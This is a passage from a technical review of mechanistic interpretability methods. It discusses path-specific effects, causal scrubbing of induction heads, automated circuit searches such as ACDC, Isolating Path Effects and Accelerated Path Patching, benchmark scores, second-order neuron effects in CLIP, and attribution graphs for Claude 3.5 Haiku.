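In both populations, R is 1 for two thirds of untreated patients and one third of treated ones, so a randomised trial can't tell the populations apart. Suppose R affects the outcome by two routes, one carrying its treated value and the other its untreated value, and the outcome is bad only if both values are 0. Nobody in population 1 has a bad outcome, because R differs between the two conditions for everyone. In population 2, everyone in group 3 has a bad outcome. The result depends on each person's combination of treated and untreated values, which a trial can't reveal because it can give each person only one treatment. Linear systems are an exception, because the two routes' contributions add up and their separate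 averages are enough.

This problem occurs in medical research. *Quantifying an Adherence Path-Specific Effect of Antiretroviral Therapy* (2014) studied HIV treatment in Nigeria, where a drug's toxicity affects both the patient's health and whether the patient keeps taking the drug. Toxicity is therefore a recanting witness for the effect that runs through adherence, and recording it doesn't solve the problem. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) considers a graph with four paths from treatment to outcome, and the effects along two of them still can't be estimated without stronger assumptions.

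Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, suggest thinking of a treatment as several components that each affect the outcome by their own route and that a future trial might give separately. The tree rewriting treats a network's input similarly, but it also copies everything between the input and the output, which is impossible with a patient.

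In the two-layer example, f₀ becomes a recanting witness when a researcher changes x₃ but not x₁, because it has to supply f₀(c) to f₁ and f₀(r) to the final sum. This situation is normal in a transformer, where most components feed many later ones. It causes no difficulty because researchers can run f₀ on both prompts and send each result where it is needed. They can therefore compute the path-specific effect instead of estimating it from a population.

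### Four versions of the induction account

The transformer in the induction study has two layers with eight attention heads each and no MLP layers. It adds positional information only to the queries and keys, so the residual stream never contains any. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used attention patterns to identify heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads and head 0.0 as a previous-token head.

They illustrate induction with the lyric "I missed you so bad, I missed you so". After the first "so", the model predicts "much". After the second, it correctly predicts "bad". In the textbook account, the two kinds of head work together as they do in the name-finding circuit: head 0.0 marks "bad" with the preceding "so", and an induction head at the second "so" finds the mark and copies "bad". This makes three claims about what an induction head reads:

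- Its query depends only on the current token, which it reads directly from the stream.
- Its keys depend only on what the previous-token head wrote.
- Its values depend only on the token at the attended position, again read directly.

The researchers tested the account on the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web texts that the model hadn't seen in training. At each token, they measured the absolute change in loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. As a baseline, they fed an unrelated text into all paths through the two induction heads and left the other paths alone, which changed the loss by an average of 0.702 per token. In this study, 0% therefore means that a claim does no better than saying the two heads don't matter.

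| Version of the account | Values | Queries | Keys | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| With paths through other first-layer heads | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| With matching on up to three tokens | | | | 55.2% |
| With repetition by head 1.5 | | | | 73.5% |

Each of the first three columns tests one claim while leaving the head's other inputs intact. In the textbook version, the three separate shortfalls add up to 134 percentage points, but the joint shortfall is only 72, as expected if the inputs work like an AND gate. A head that attends to the wrong word has already lost most of the prediction, so also giving it the wrong values does little more damage.

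Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed the second version after looking at the first-layer heads. Several of these heads attend substantially to their own position, and to that extent they just write a transformed copy of the current token. The induction heads could be reading these copies along with the original, so the researchers added eight paths for the values and eight for the query, one through each first-layer head. To test the query, they made a spliced text with the last token from the real text and everything before it from the counterfactual one. Both scores rose by more than 20 points, so the information was mostly as described in the textbook account, but it reached the induction heads through more paths than that account includes.

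The score for the keys hardly improved when the researchers added paths from the preceding token through all the first-layer heads, but they had also removed any information from earlier tokens. This suggested that earlier tokens matter. Head 0.6, for example, attends to several recent tokens, which would let the model match a longer phrase. In the lyric, "missed you so" is better evidence for "bad" than "so" alone. Allowing three tokens of context for both queries and keys raised their joint score from 52.5% to 59.5%, and three was the shortest window that worked well.

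To find the rest, they held individual texts fixed, tried many counterfactual texts for each, and recorded whether the loss at each token rose or fell. One text mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. After the second "Newport", the intact model predicts "Folk" by induction. The patched model was worse at induction and therefore did better on "Jazz". But it was worse at predicting "Newport" itself and other names that had already appeared, even where the text wasn't repeating an earlier phrase.

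Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that head 1.5 also does what they call parroting. Regardless of the current token, it attends to earlier tokens of a kind that tends to recur, such as names, and raises their probability. The three-token account left about 24% of the baseline effect unexplained on tokens where induction helps, but 54% on a set of repeated tokens that excluded the 200 most common ones. Letting head 1.5's keys depend on the attended token raised the overall score by 18 points, to 73.5%.

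We learn little about induction from this last gain. The experiment measures everything that two heads contribute on ordinary text, so even a perfectly accurate account of induction alone could not have reached 100%. A list of all paths scores 100% automatically, so a rising score is informative only if the added paths are few and there is a reason for them. The second and third additions meet these conditions fairly well, since each followed from a specific observation about what the heads attend to.

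An earlier study from Redwood Research, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, used the same kind of model and the same three heads, and found a similar pattern. The simple account recovered 35% of the heads' contribution, and a version with a three-token window recovered 76%. The study also identified first-layer heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Because every copy has the same embedding, their output is about the same as if they attended only to the current token. Including these heads in full raised the score to 91%, and treating them as if they attended only to the current token, a more specific claim, gave 86%. These scores are not comparable with the 73.5% because the study covered only tokens after which induction tends to help, and it compared average losses, which is more lenient than averaging the absolute change at each token.

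### What the replacement prompt decides

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also compared ways of replacing the input. They prompted GPT-2 small with text of the form "The organization estimates that N-", with N between 0 and 100. The model tends to continue with a somewhat larger number, often a round one. For each of its 144 attention heads, they changed the input to all paths through that head, either by substituting another number for N or by adding random noise to the number's embedding. Adding noise identified more heads than substituting another number did.

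Heads 5.6 and 6.1 show why. The intact model continues with a number 88.1% of the time.

| Heads affected | Chance of a number, with noise | Chance of a number, with another N |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All 144 | 26.9% | 88.1% |

The researchers suggest that these two heads help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. Noise destroys that information, but another value of N preserves it, so the heads work as before. The last row is stronger evidence of this. Replacing N for all heads changed the model's predictions more overall than noise did (a KL divergence between the old and new probabilities of 3.1 against 2.3), but the probability of getting some number did not change. As with the prompts about Merkel and Biden, substitution detects only what differs between the two prompts.

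*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general version of this for a simplified one-block model, in which the choice of output depends on a weighted sum of contributions. Patching a component shifts the sum in proportion to the difference between its values on the two prompts, while removing it shifts the sum in proportion to its value on one prompt. Neither shift limits the size of the other. For example, if a component contributes 5 to the sum on both prompts, patching it changes nothing, but removing it changes the sum by 5.

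So neither replacement is correct in general. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prefer to substitute a similar prompt because this keeps the network's activations closer to normal and makes the claim under test more precise. They admit that without knowing the true mechanism, they can't say which method represents it better. Researchers can report their choice, as *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* does by evaluating each circuit together with a stated replacement rule.

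### Claims that pass although they are incomplete

A high proportion explained means that the listed paths are sufficient, not that they are the only ones that contribute. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical components. With five voters, any three determine the result, so a claim that only those three matter would have an unexplained effect of zero. The same is true for each of the ten possible sets of three.

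On the number-completion task, the researchers added heads in order of their individual effects and recovered 98% of the effect with eight of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Those eight are a good approximation on these prompts, but some of the other 136 may well have the same function.

The completeness test from the name-finding study would reveal the missing voters, because when one of the three is removed, the proposed circuit loses its majority but the full model keeps its own. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) uses a related approach to find such components. It tests sets of heads instead of single heads, while holding other randomly chosen heads fixed so that they can't compensate.

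Averaging can also hide errors. Suppose a model's loss is 1 on one prompt and 3 on another, and after patching it is 3 and 1. The average is still 2, although the patched model behaves differently on both prompts. Causal scrubbing, a more general method that also tests claims about what information each component carries, usually compares average losses. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives examples in which a false account passes completely for this reason. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score has the same weakness because it is also a difference between averages.

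Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by taking the absolute difference for each token before averaging, but this counts every random fluctuation as a failure of the explanation. In the discussion of *Practical pitfalls*, a defender of average loss argued that an explanation shouldn't have to reproduce noise unrelated to why a model does well. Both positions are reasonable, but they suit different aims. The average may be enough to explain why a model is accurate overall, but it isn't enough to predict what the model will do on a particular prompt.

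Paths can also cancel each other. Suppose that f₀(x) is close to −x on the tested prompts, so that the direct path and the path through f₀ cancel. Changing either path alone alters the output, but changing both with the same c doesn't, so the pair counts as unimportant. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider this the right answer for those prompts, but warn that the two paths might not cancel on others. This is one reason they limit every claim to the distribution of prompts on which they tested it. Even within that distribution, a finite sample can miss rare inputs with large errors.

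Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, take the opposite view and treat cancelling paths as part of the mechanism to be explained. They also point out that a path's measured effect depends on which other paths are already patched. Their example computes a + b − ab, with a hidden unit that multiplies a by b. For inputs of 0 and 1, this is the OR gate min(1, a + b). Suppose both inputs are 1, so the output is 1. Patching one path at a time to its value at zero input gives effects of +1 for each of the two direct paths and −1 for each of the two paths through the product, which add up to 0. If the other three paths are already patched, each direct path has an effect of +1 and each path through the product has an effect of 0, so the effects add up to 2.

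We therefore still need to consider interactions when we measure paths instead of components. Liu and colleagues account for them by moving the input gradually from a baseline to its actual value and adding up each path's share of the change along the way. In the example, this assigns −½ to each path through the product, and the total is 1, which is correct. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues change all the unimportant paths at once, so their test doesn't rely on adding up separate effects, but it also can't measure how much any one path contributes.

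It is less clear how much this matters in trained networks. Liu and colleagues examined the 16,384 paths leading out of one neuron in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They patched all the paths with positive contributions together, then all those with negative ones, and both times the effect was close to the sum of the separate contributions. But cancellation was common. Across the neurons of that layer, the total size of the positive and negative contributions, divided by the size of the net effect, was about three times as large when they counted whole paths as when they counted only the connections to the next layer.

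## Searching a model for the paths that matter, and what the search costs

In the induction study, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues began with a textbook account of which paths matter and extended it by hand over several rounds. Most behaviours have no such account, and GPT-2 small has trillions of paths, so researchers have written programs to search for the important ones. Some programs test one connection between two components at a time, and others test a whole route from input to output. Connections are far fewer and take less compute to test, but a list of important connections doesn't show which routes the model uses.

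### Nodes, edges and complete paths

*How to do patching fast*, a 2024 post about the AutoCircuit software library, distinguishes three interventions that are easy to confuse. Suppose component A feeds B, and B feeds both C and D. Node patching, which is ordinary activation patching, replaces A's output everywhere. Edge patching replaces A's output only in B's input, but B's changed output then goes to both C and D. Path patching changes a single route, such as A → B → C → output, so D must still receive B's original output.

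Edge patching is cheap because the residual stream is a sum. If the sender's output is a on the clean prompt and a′ on the corrupted one, the reader's input x should become

x + (a′ − a).

Once a run on the corrupted prompt has saved a′, one more run is enough. The software computes a as usual and adds the difference when the calculation gets to the reader. It can patch any number of edges in the same run, because each reader just receives its own total of differences. Normalisation doesn't interfere as long as it counts as part of the reader, which is how circuit-finding methods treat it, according to Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*

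When the route from A to C passes through B, finding the change that reaches C requires running B again on the changed input, because subtraction alone isn't enough. The change is f_B(x_B + a′ − a) − f_B(x_B), where f_B is the function B computes and x_B is its original input. In the name-finding study, Wang and colleagues counted routes through MLP layers as part of each connection, so they needed an extra run for each one.

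The tree rewriting can test any set of paths, but the computation it needs can grow exponentially with the number of layers when copies of a component receive different inputs. Edge patching computes each component only once per run, so it can't test every claim about paths. For example, a component B might carry one piece of information from A to C and another from E to D. Patching only the paths A → B → C and E → B → D requires two versions of B's output, but edge patching produces only one. A circuit diagram with the edges A → B, E → B, B → C and B → D appears to contain four routes, although the model uses only two.

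### Pruning edges one at a time

The best-known edge search is ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced in 2023. ACDC starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. At each component, it corrupts the incoming edges one at a time and measures how much further each corruption shifts the model's predicted probabilities from their original values. If the added shift is below a threshold, the edge stays corrupted for the rest of the search.

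On the year-comparison task from Hanna and colleagues, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. On the name task, one run took eight minutes on an A100 GPU and kept nine heads, all among the 26 in the known circuit. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

ACDC missed the negative name movers except at very low thresholds, where it also kept many heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. The order in which it tests edges can also affect the circuit it finds, as it did on an induction task. With Y = min(1, A + B), ACDC would discard whichever edge it tested first, because the other is enough, and then keep the second because no backup remains. The resulting circuit would give the right output but omit one of the two edges that contribute to it.

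### Following a change along one route

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, search for complete paths instead, with a method called Isolating Path Effects. Take the path a → b → c → output. Let f be the function each component computes, x its input in the clean run, and x′ its input in the corrupted run. The method works out the change in each component's message, Δm, in order:

Δm_a = f_a(x′_a) − f_a(x_a)

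Δm_b = f_b(x_b + Δm_a) − f_b(x_b)

Δm_c = f_c(x_c + Δm_b) − f_c(x_c)

It then adds Δm_c to the final residual stream and recomputes the logits. The researcher can remove the path instead of replacing its content by starting with Δm_a = −f_a(x_a). Everything else that b and c read keeps its clean value, so the change can't spread to other routes. In the tree rewriting, this changes only one copy of the input. Each test runs only the components on the path, which takes much less compute than running the whole model.

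There are still too many paths to test them all, so the program searches backwards from the output. It first scores each component's direct connection to the logits by removing or replacing the component's whole output. If the score reaches a threshold, the program adds each possible earlier component to the front of the path and scores the longer paths the same way. A path is complete when it reaches the input embedding.

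For removal, the score is the percentage by which the right answer's logit falls. For replacement, it is the average of two relative changes in probability, the rise for the corrupted prompt's answer and the fall for the original answer. If the first probability doubles and the second halves, the score is 1.

Searching forwards from the input would let the program reuse messages it has already computed. But a path that stops partway through the model can affect the output through every possible continuation, so scoring it exactly would take a full run. Brunello and colleagues tried estimating the score from gradients, but the estimates were poor in the early layers, where a forward search starts.

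### When a partial path hides a stronger one

The backward search assumes that no extension of a partial path matters more than the partial path itself. If the connection from b to the output scores below the threshold, the program never tests what feeds b. Brunello and colleagues justify this assumption by observing that longer paths tend to have less influence on the output.

The assumption is safe if b is linear and everything that feeds it pushes the output in the same direction. The effect of b is then the sum of the effects of its extensions, so none of them can exceed the total. It fails when the inputs cancel. Suppose b computes a₁ − a₂, both inputs equal 5 in the clean run, and b's output goes straight to the right answer's score. Since b outputs 0, removing it changes nothing and the search drops it. But removing only the path through a₁ gives

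Δm_b = (0 − 5) − (5 − 5) = −5.

The discarded partial path has an effect of 0, but one of its extensions has an effect of 5. Replacement has the same problem if both inputs change by the same amount.

In their detailed analysis of the name task, Brunello and colleagues also kept only paths that raise the right answer's score, which makes partial cancellation a problem too. If a₁ contributes +2 through b and a₂ contributes −5, the net effect of b is −3, so the search discards b along with the helpful path from a₁. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because b's score is negative. We don't know how often this happens in language models, but cancellation was common in the small digit-recognition network that Liu and colleagues studied.

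Even so, with a threshold of 10⁻⁴, the method recovered 97.5% of the known nodes and 47.6% of the known edges in the name-finding circuit. Brunello and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the much larger number of possible edges. Recovery rates alone are weak evidence, because a search that kept everything would score 100% on both.

The reference edges are also less certain than the nodes. To turn the diagram from Wang and colleagues into a list of edges, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery* connected every member of one group of heads to every member of the next, which gave 1,041 edges. Some of these edges may have no effect, so a method that omits them isn't necessarily wrong.

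### Paths whose effects don't add up

The scores for two paths can each be correct and still add up to the wrong total. Let a = 1, b = a and c = (a + b)², where c is the output. The value of a affects c both directly and through b.

| Routes removed | Output | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1 + 1)² = 4 | 0 |
| Direct route | (0 + 1)² = 1 | 3 |
| Route through b | (1 + 0)² = 1 | 3 |
| Both | (0 + 0)² = 0 | 4 |

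The drops in output from removing each route separately add up to 6, but the full output is only 4. This is because the square contains the term 2ab, and removing either route eliminates all of it, as in the A × B example.

Tan and colleagues derive a general version for two edges that enter the same component. For small changes, the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects by approximately

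Δm₁ᵀ Q Δm₂,

where Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the component's input. In the example Q is 2 and both changes are −1, so the difference is 2. The output falls by 4 instead of the 6 that the separate effects predict. The formula is exact here because a square has no higher derivatives.

Tan and colleagues also trained a graph neural network to pick out circuit edges in small artificial transformers whose circuits they already knew. On 16 new cases, its median accuracy was 0.946 when the network could pass information between related edges and 0.926 when it couldn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gain is small, and they don't claim that interactions between edges explain it.

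Non-additivity matters for Isolating Path Effects because the benchmark that Brunello and colleagues used accepts scores only for edges, so they gave each edge the sum of the scores of all the paths that contain it. In the example, the connection from c to the output belongs to both paths and would get a score of 6, although cutting it has an effect of 4. An edge that many paths share can therefore rank too high, and the ranking doesn't show which paths the edge belonged to.

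### Scores on a shared benchmark

The benchmark comes from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*. It takes a method's ranking of edges, builds circuits of increasing size from 0.1% of the edges up to all of them, and replaces every other edge's message with its value from the corrupted prompt. Let m be the resulting logit difference. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f(C) = [m(C) − m(nothing kept)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing kept)],

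so 0 means that the circuit does no better than keeping nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Plotting f against the proportion of edges kept gives a curve and two scores:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and it can exceed 1 if the circuits prefer the right answer more strongly than the full model does.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. The best possible value is 0, and a circuit that does the task too well is penalised just like one that does it badly.

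A ranking that recovers nothing until the circuit includes half the edges would get 0.25 and 0.75, because the curve must still rise to 1 when the circuit includes the whole model. Random rankings score almost exactly the same. The area is also measured on a linear scale, so circuits with more than a fifth of the edges account for 80% of its width, and the very small circuits that researchers might hope to understand contribute little to it.

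The table gives the results on the name task that Brunello and colleagues report.

| Ranking method | GPT-2 CPR | GPT-2 CMD | Qwen-2.5 CPR | Qwen-2.5 CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Patch each edge | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| Estimate each edge from gradients | 1.82 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.01 |
| Remove paths | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Replace paths | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

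On GPT-2 small, replacing paths works about as well as patching every edge and much better than removing paths. Brunello and colleagues expected this gap between replacing and removing because the benchmark itself tests circuits by replacement.

The scores of 2.24 and 0.02 can't come from the same circuits, because an average faithfulness of 2.24 means an average distance from 1 of at least 1.24. The benchmark must therefore have used two selections of edges, presumably one that favours helpful edges and one that includes strong edges of either sign. A CPR of 2.24 shows that the method can find edges that help with the task, but circuits that more than double the model's preference for the right answer don't describe the model's normal behaviour well.

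On Qwen-2.5, a newer model with 0.5 billion parameters, the path method scores only a little better than chance. Brunello and colleagues suggest it found too few edges for a model with so many more layers. The search mostly returns different combinations of the same edges. A lower threshold might fix this, but the computation required grows exponentially as the threshold falls, and they consider the current version unsuitable for much larger models.

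This explanation is plausible, although they didn't test it by running a longer search. It may be incomplete, because patching every edge also gives a poor CMD on Qwen-2.5, and that method can't miss an edge. Mueller and colleagues suggest this could be because they used fewer prompts, as the method is slow, or because scores for single edges may not predict what happens when many edges change together.

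*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which the path method's scores held up on hidden test prompts. The highest CPR there came from an entry that averaged several edge-scoring methods, with 2.43 on GPT-2 and 1.88 on Qwen-2.5. So far, scoring whole paths hasn't produced better circuits by these measures, though neither measure checks whether the paths themselves are right.

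### Saving effort by discarding heads first

Another way to reduce the computation is to search a smaller model. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) introduces Accelerated Path Patching, which first discards attention heads using a pruning test that takes little compute, then runs an automated version of path patching on the rest.

The standard pruning test scores a head by the size of its weights and activations, and it tends to remove heads that only become active on particular inputs, such as induction heads. Andersen and colleagues therefore added a second test that scores a head by the difference between its activations on the clean and corrupted prompts. This test keeps the specialised heads but can remove previous-token heads, which behave the same way on both prompts, so the researchers keep any head that passes either test.

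Pruning removed 56% of the heads on average and reduced arithmetic operations by more, between 60% and 93% (a factor of 2.45 to 14.87). Path patching tests pairs of senders and receivers, so if 44% of the heads remain, only about 19% of the pairs do.

The faster search found somewhat worse circuits. They were slightly smaller than those from the full search and restored an average of 70.4% of the original logit difference across five tasks and four models, compared with 76.0% for the full search. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the faster search found 18 of the full search's 21 heads, plus one other, and the restored share fell from 97% to 82%. In GPT-2 large, it found fewer than half of the full search's 193 heads, and the share fell from 93% to 68%.

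A search that misses some heads doesn't always produce a worse circuit. On a pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, the two searches found circuits of 126 and 125 heads, but only 60 heads were in both. The faster search's circuit restored more of the logit difference, 77% against 69%. Several different sets of components can be sufficient, as with the majority vote in the path-patching study, so overlap with one known circuit is a poor measure of quality.

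Pruning heads before path patching relies on the pruning test being right, because path patching can't recover a head that has been removed. The test scores each head separately, so it doesn't measure how heads work together. Andersen and colleagues also left out MLP layers, which limits the method on tasks such as recalling facts.

### Why strong edges need not form a path

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that A can strongly affect B, and B can strongly affect C, without A affecting C. If so, a list of strong edges can't replace the path search. The paper uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but the boulder isn't the reason the hiker is alive, since the hiker would have survived without it.

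The boulder threatens the hiker but also makes the hiker duck, and these two effects cancel, as in the erasure example. A path-specific test would detect the path through ducking, because the hiker dies if the boulder still rolls but the hiker doesn't react to it.

Two strong edges can also fail to produce a path effect even when there is only one route. Let A = 4, B = A + 4, and C = f_C(B), where f_C(B) is 1 if B is at least 3 and 0 otherwise. Removing A reduces B from 8 to 4, and removing B changes C from 1 to 0. Both edges look strong, but the effect of A along A → B → C is f_C(4) − f_C(8) = 1 − 1 = 0, because B stays above 3 when A is removed.

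Mueller cites two conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that together guarantee a chain holds. A must be able to bring about every value that B can take, and every route from A to C must pass through B. The threshold example violates the first, and the boulder example violates the second. Mueller expects both conditions to fail for most neurons and attention heads, since each one takes input from many others and there are many routes around it. The whole residual stream at the end of a layer satisfies the second condition, but it is too large to interpret as a single unit.

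These examples are all-or-nothing, while effects in neural networks come in degrees. Mueller argues that they still apply, because the size of an effect isn't preserved along a chain either, and because researchers turn degrees back into yes or no when they use a threshold to decide what belongs in a circuit. Mueller advises treating each edge as a claim about two neighbouring components only. Isolating Path Effects computes the effect of the whole chain instead of inferring it from the edges, with the drawback already described.

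Requiring every component to affect the final output can instead leave out the steps that build an important intermediate result. In Pythia 70M, a small language model, earlier researchers had found a circuit that continues numbered lists. It contained a learned feature for "the next item in a sequence", but nothing that fed this feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target instead of the model's answer. The new circuit included features for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences. It also included features for numbers inside citations, which may only reflect the prompts used.

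## Neurons in CLIP and features in Claude: effects traced with attention held fixed

Path searches take a lot of computation partly because researchers have to rerun every nonlinear component along each route. The calculation is much simpler if researchers hold the attention weights at their values from the clean run. Each head then only multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds the results, so the contributions of different routes also add up, and one formula can cover many of them.

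Two groups have traced effects this way, one through an image model and the other through a language model.

### The two-step effect of a neuron

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI trained together on pictures and their captions. Each network turns its input into a vector, and an image's vector should point in nearly the same direction as a matching caption's vector. A user can therefore classify an image without training CLIP on the categories, by comparing the image's vector with those of phrases such as "A photo of a dog" and picking the closest match.

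The image network is a transformer whose tokens are patches of the image instead of pieces of words. An extra token, the class token, collects information from the patches through attention. After the last layer, the model multiplies the class token's vector by a fixed matrix P to get the image's vector.

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) studied what single neurons in CLIP do. Direct effects revealed little, because only a neuron's activation at the class token can reach the output directly, and the MLP layers' direct contributions are nearly the same for every image. Total effects were not much more informative, because many neurons encode the same concept and removing one of them changes little. They therefore measured the two-step effect, which runs from the neuron through one later attention layer to the output.

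Let pᵢ be the neuron's activation at token i, and let w be the fixed vector that it writes. The neuron then adds pᵢw to the stream at that token. A later head adds

Σᵢ aᵢ W zᵢ

to the class token, where zᵢ is the stream at token i, aᵢ is the attention that the class token pays to it, and W is a fixed matrix that combines the head's value and output weights. Since zᵢ includes pᵢw, the neuron's share of the head's output is Σᵢ aᵢpᵢWw. Multiplying by P and adding up the heads in all later layers gives the two-step effect:

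φ = Σ(later heads) Σᵢ (pᵢaᵢ)(PWw).

The factor pᵢaᵢ depends on the image, while PWw depends only on the trained weights. If a neuron has an activation of 3 on one patch and a head gives that patch 0.4 of its attention, the neuron contributes 1.2 times that head's PWw. The full formula also includes the scale factors from normalisation.

The formula leaves out every route through a later MLP layer, every route through two or more attention layers, and any change the neuron causes in the attention weights.

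### Why ordinary ablation hid these effects

To see how much the two-step effects matter, Gandelsman and colleagues removed them for all the neurons in one layer at once, replacing each neuron's φ with its average over about 5,000 images and leaving the rest of the calculation unchanged. They compared this with ordinary mean ablation of the same neurons, which measures total effects. The table shows the results for layer 9 of a 12-layer version of CLIP, tested on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs.

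| | Two-step effects | Total effects |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy after removal | 29.6% | 52.3% |
| Variance explained by one direction per neuron | 48.2% | 11.0% |

The researchers attribute the difference in accuracy to self-repair, in which later components make up for what is missing. Redundancy between neurons can't explain the difference, because both tests remove the whole layer's contribution together and leave in place any neurons in other layers that already encode the same concepts. The difference must come almost entirely from the routes that the formula omits, whose net effect is to restore accuracy. Self-repair would have this effect, but so would the erasure pattern, in which a later component already opposes these neurons in the intact model.

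The second row of the table describes each neuron's effect on the output. This effect is a vector whose direction can differ from image to image, because different heads can send the same neuron's output in different directions. Even so, accuracy hardly changed when each two-step effect was replaced with a constant plus a multiple of a single direction for each neuron, although that direction accounts for less than half of the variance. Total effects vary much more because they include the responses of later components.

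Each neuron mattered for fewer than 2% of images. Removing its two-step effect from all the other images barely changed accuracy, but removing it only from the images where it was largest reduced accuracy significantly. The same patterns held in a larger version of CLIP, although the largest drop in accuracy from removing one layer's effects was smaller and the drops were spread over more layers.

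Gandelsman and colleagues could describe a neuron's direction as a combination of text vectors because CLIP represents images and text in the same vector space. When they replaced each neuron's direction with a combination of 128 short descriptions, accuracy was close to the intact model's. Many neurons had several unrelated meanings. For example, one neuron's descriptions include "yacht" and "cabriolet", and the images on which it has the largest effects show both boats and cars.

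They then used the descriptions to make pictures that CLIP would misclassify. To get a dog classified as a deer, they looked up which other concepts share neurons with "deer" and had an image generator draw dogs alongside those things. On average, CLIP classified 22.7 of 100 such pictures as deer when the descriptions came from two-step effects, compared with 6.3 when they came from total effects. For four other pairs of categories, the two-step method succeeded with 5.3 to 8.0 pictures in 100, and the total-effect method with 0 to 2.8. Most of the pictures failed even with the two-step method. Some failures may be due to the image generator, which can leave out objects it was asked to draw.

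The method needs no additional training, but removing the effects layer by layer in the larger CLIP model took five days on an A100 GPU.

### Replacing neurons with features

A neuron that represents both yachts and convertibles is hard to use in explaining a calculation. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, therefore replaced neurons with features. They trained a second network made up of these features, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a language model's MLP layers. Features work like neurons, except that training keeps nearly all of them at zero on any given token, which makes each one more likely to represent a single recognisable concept.

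A feature computes a weighted sum of the residual stream at one layer and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is below a threshold. Its output contributes to the reconstructed MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, and an average of 235 were active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

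Such errors build up when features replace every MLP layer. In an 18-layer research model, the version with features gave the same most likely next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, although the researchers had left out the easiest ones. To study a particular prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model with three adjustments:

- They add back the reconstruction error at each layer and position as a constant.
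- They freeze every attention weight at its value on this prompt.
- They freeze the denominators that normalisation divides by.

The local model then has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. The added constants guarantee this, so the match is no evidence that the two models work the same way.

Freezing makes the connections between features linear. The activation function of an MLP layer now operates only inside the features, the softmax has become a set of fixed weights, and normalisation has become multiplication by a constant. Whatever one feature writes therefore reaches the next feature's input by multiplication and addition alone. If source feature s has activation a_s, its edge to target feature t is

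A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t),

where w(s→t) adds up all the routes from s to t through the residual stream and the attention heads. Unlike the two-step effect in CLIP, an edge includes chains of several heads, and it can end at another feature as well as at the output. The edges into t add up exactly to its input.

The effects of removing features may still not be additive. Suppose t has a threshold of 1 and receives 0.8 from one feature and 0.6 from another, so its activation is 1.4. Removing either feature brings the input below the threshold, and t drops to 0. Removing one or both therefore lowers t's activation by 1.4, so the removal interaction is −1.4. The two features behave like an AND gate even though both edges are correct.

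### From edges to an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues call the resulting diagram an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the reconstruction errors and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they need a way to find the important ones without testing each edge separately.

They replace each edge by its absolute value, rescale the edges into every node so that they add up to 1, and collect the results in a matrix A. The combined influence of all paths of any length is then

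B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. One matrix inversion therefore replaces the search through individual paths. Removing the nodes and edges with little influence on the output typically makes the graph about ten times smaller in nodes and 500 times smaller in edges, while the share of the behaviour that it explains falls by 20%.

The backward path search could discard two routes because their effects cancel. Taking absolute values prevents this, but a feature can then count as highly influential even though removing it may change nothing, for example if it raises an output by 5 along one route and lowers it by 5 along another.

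Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas feed features for Texas, and features for "capital" feed features that promote the name of a capital. Both groups feed features that promote "Austin". A shortcut also bypasses the intermediate step.

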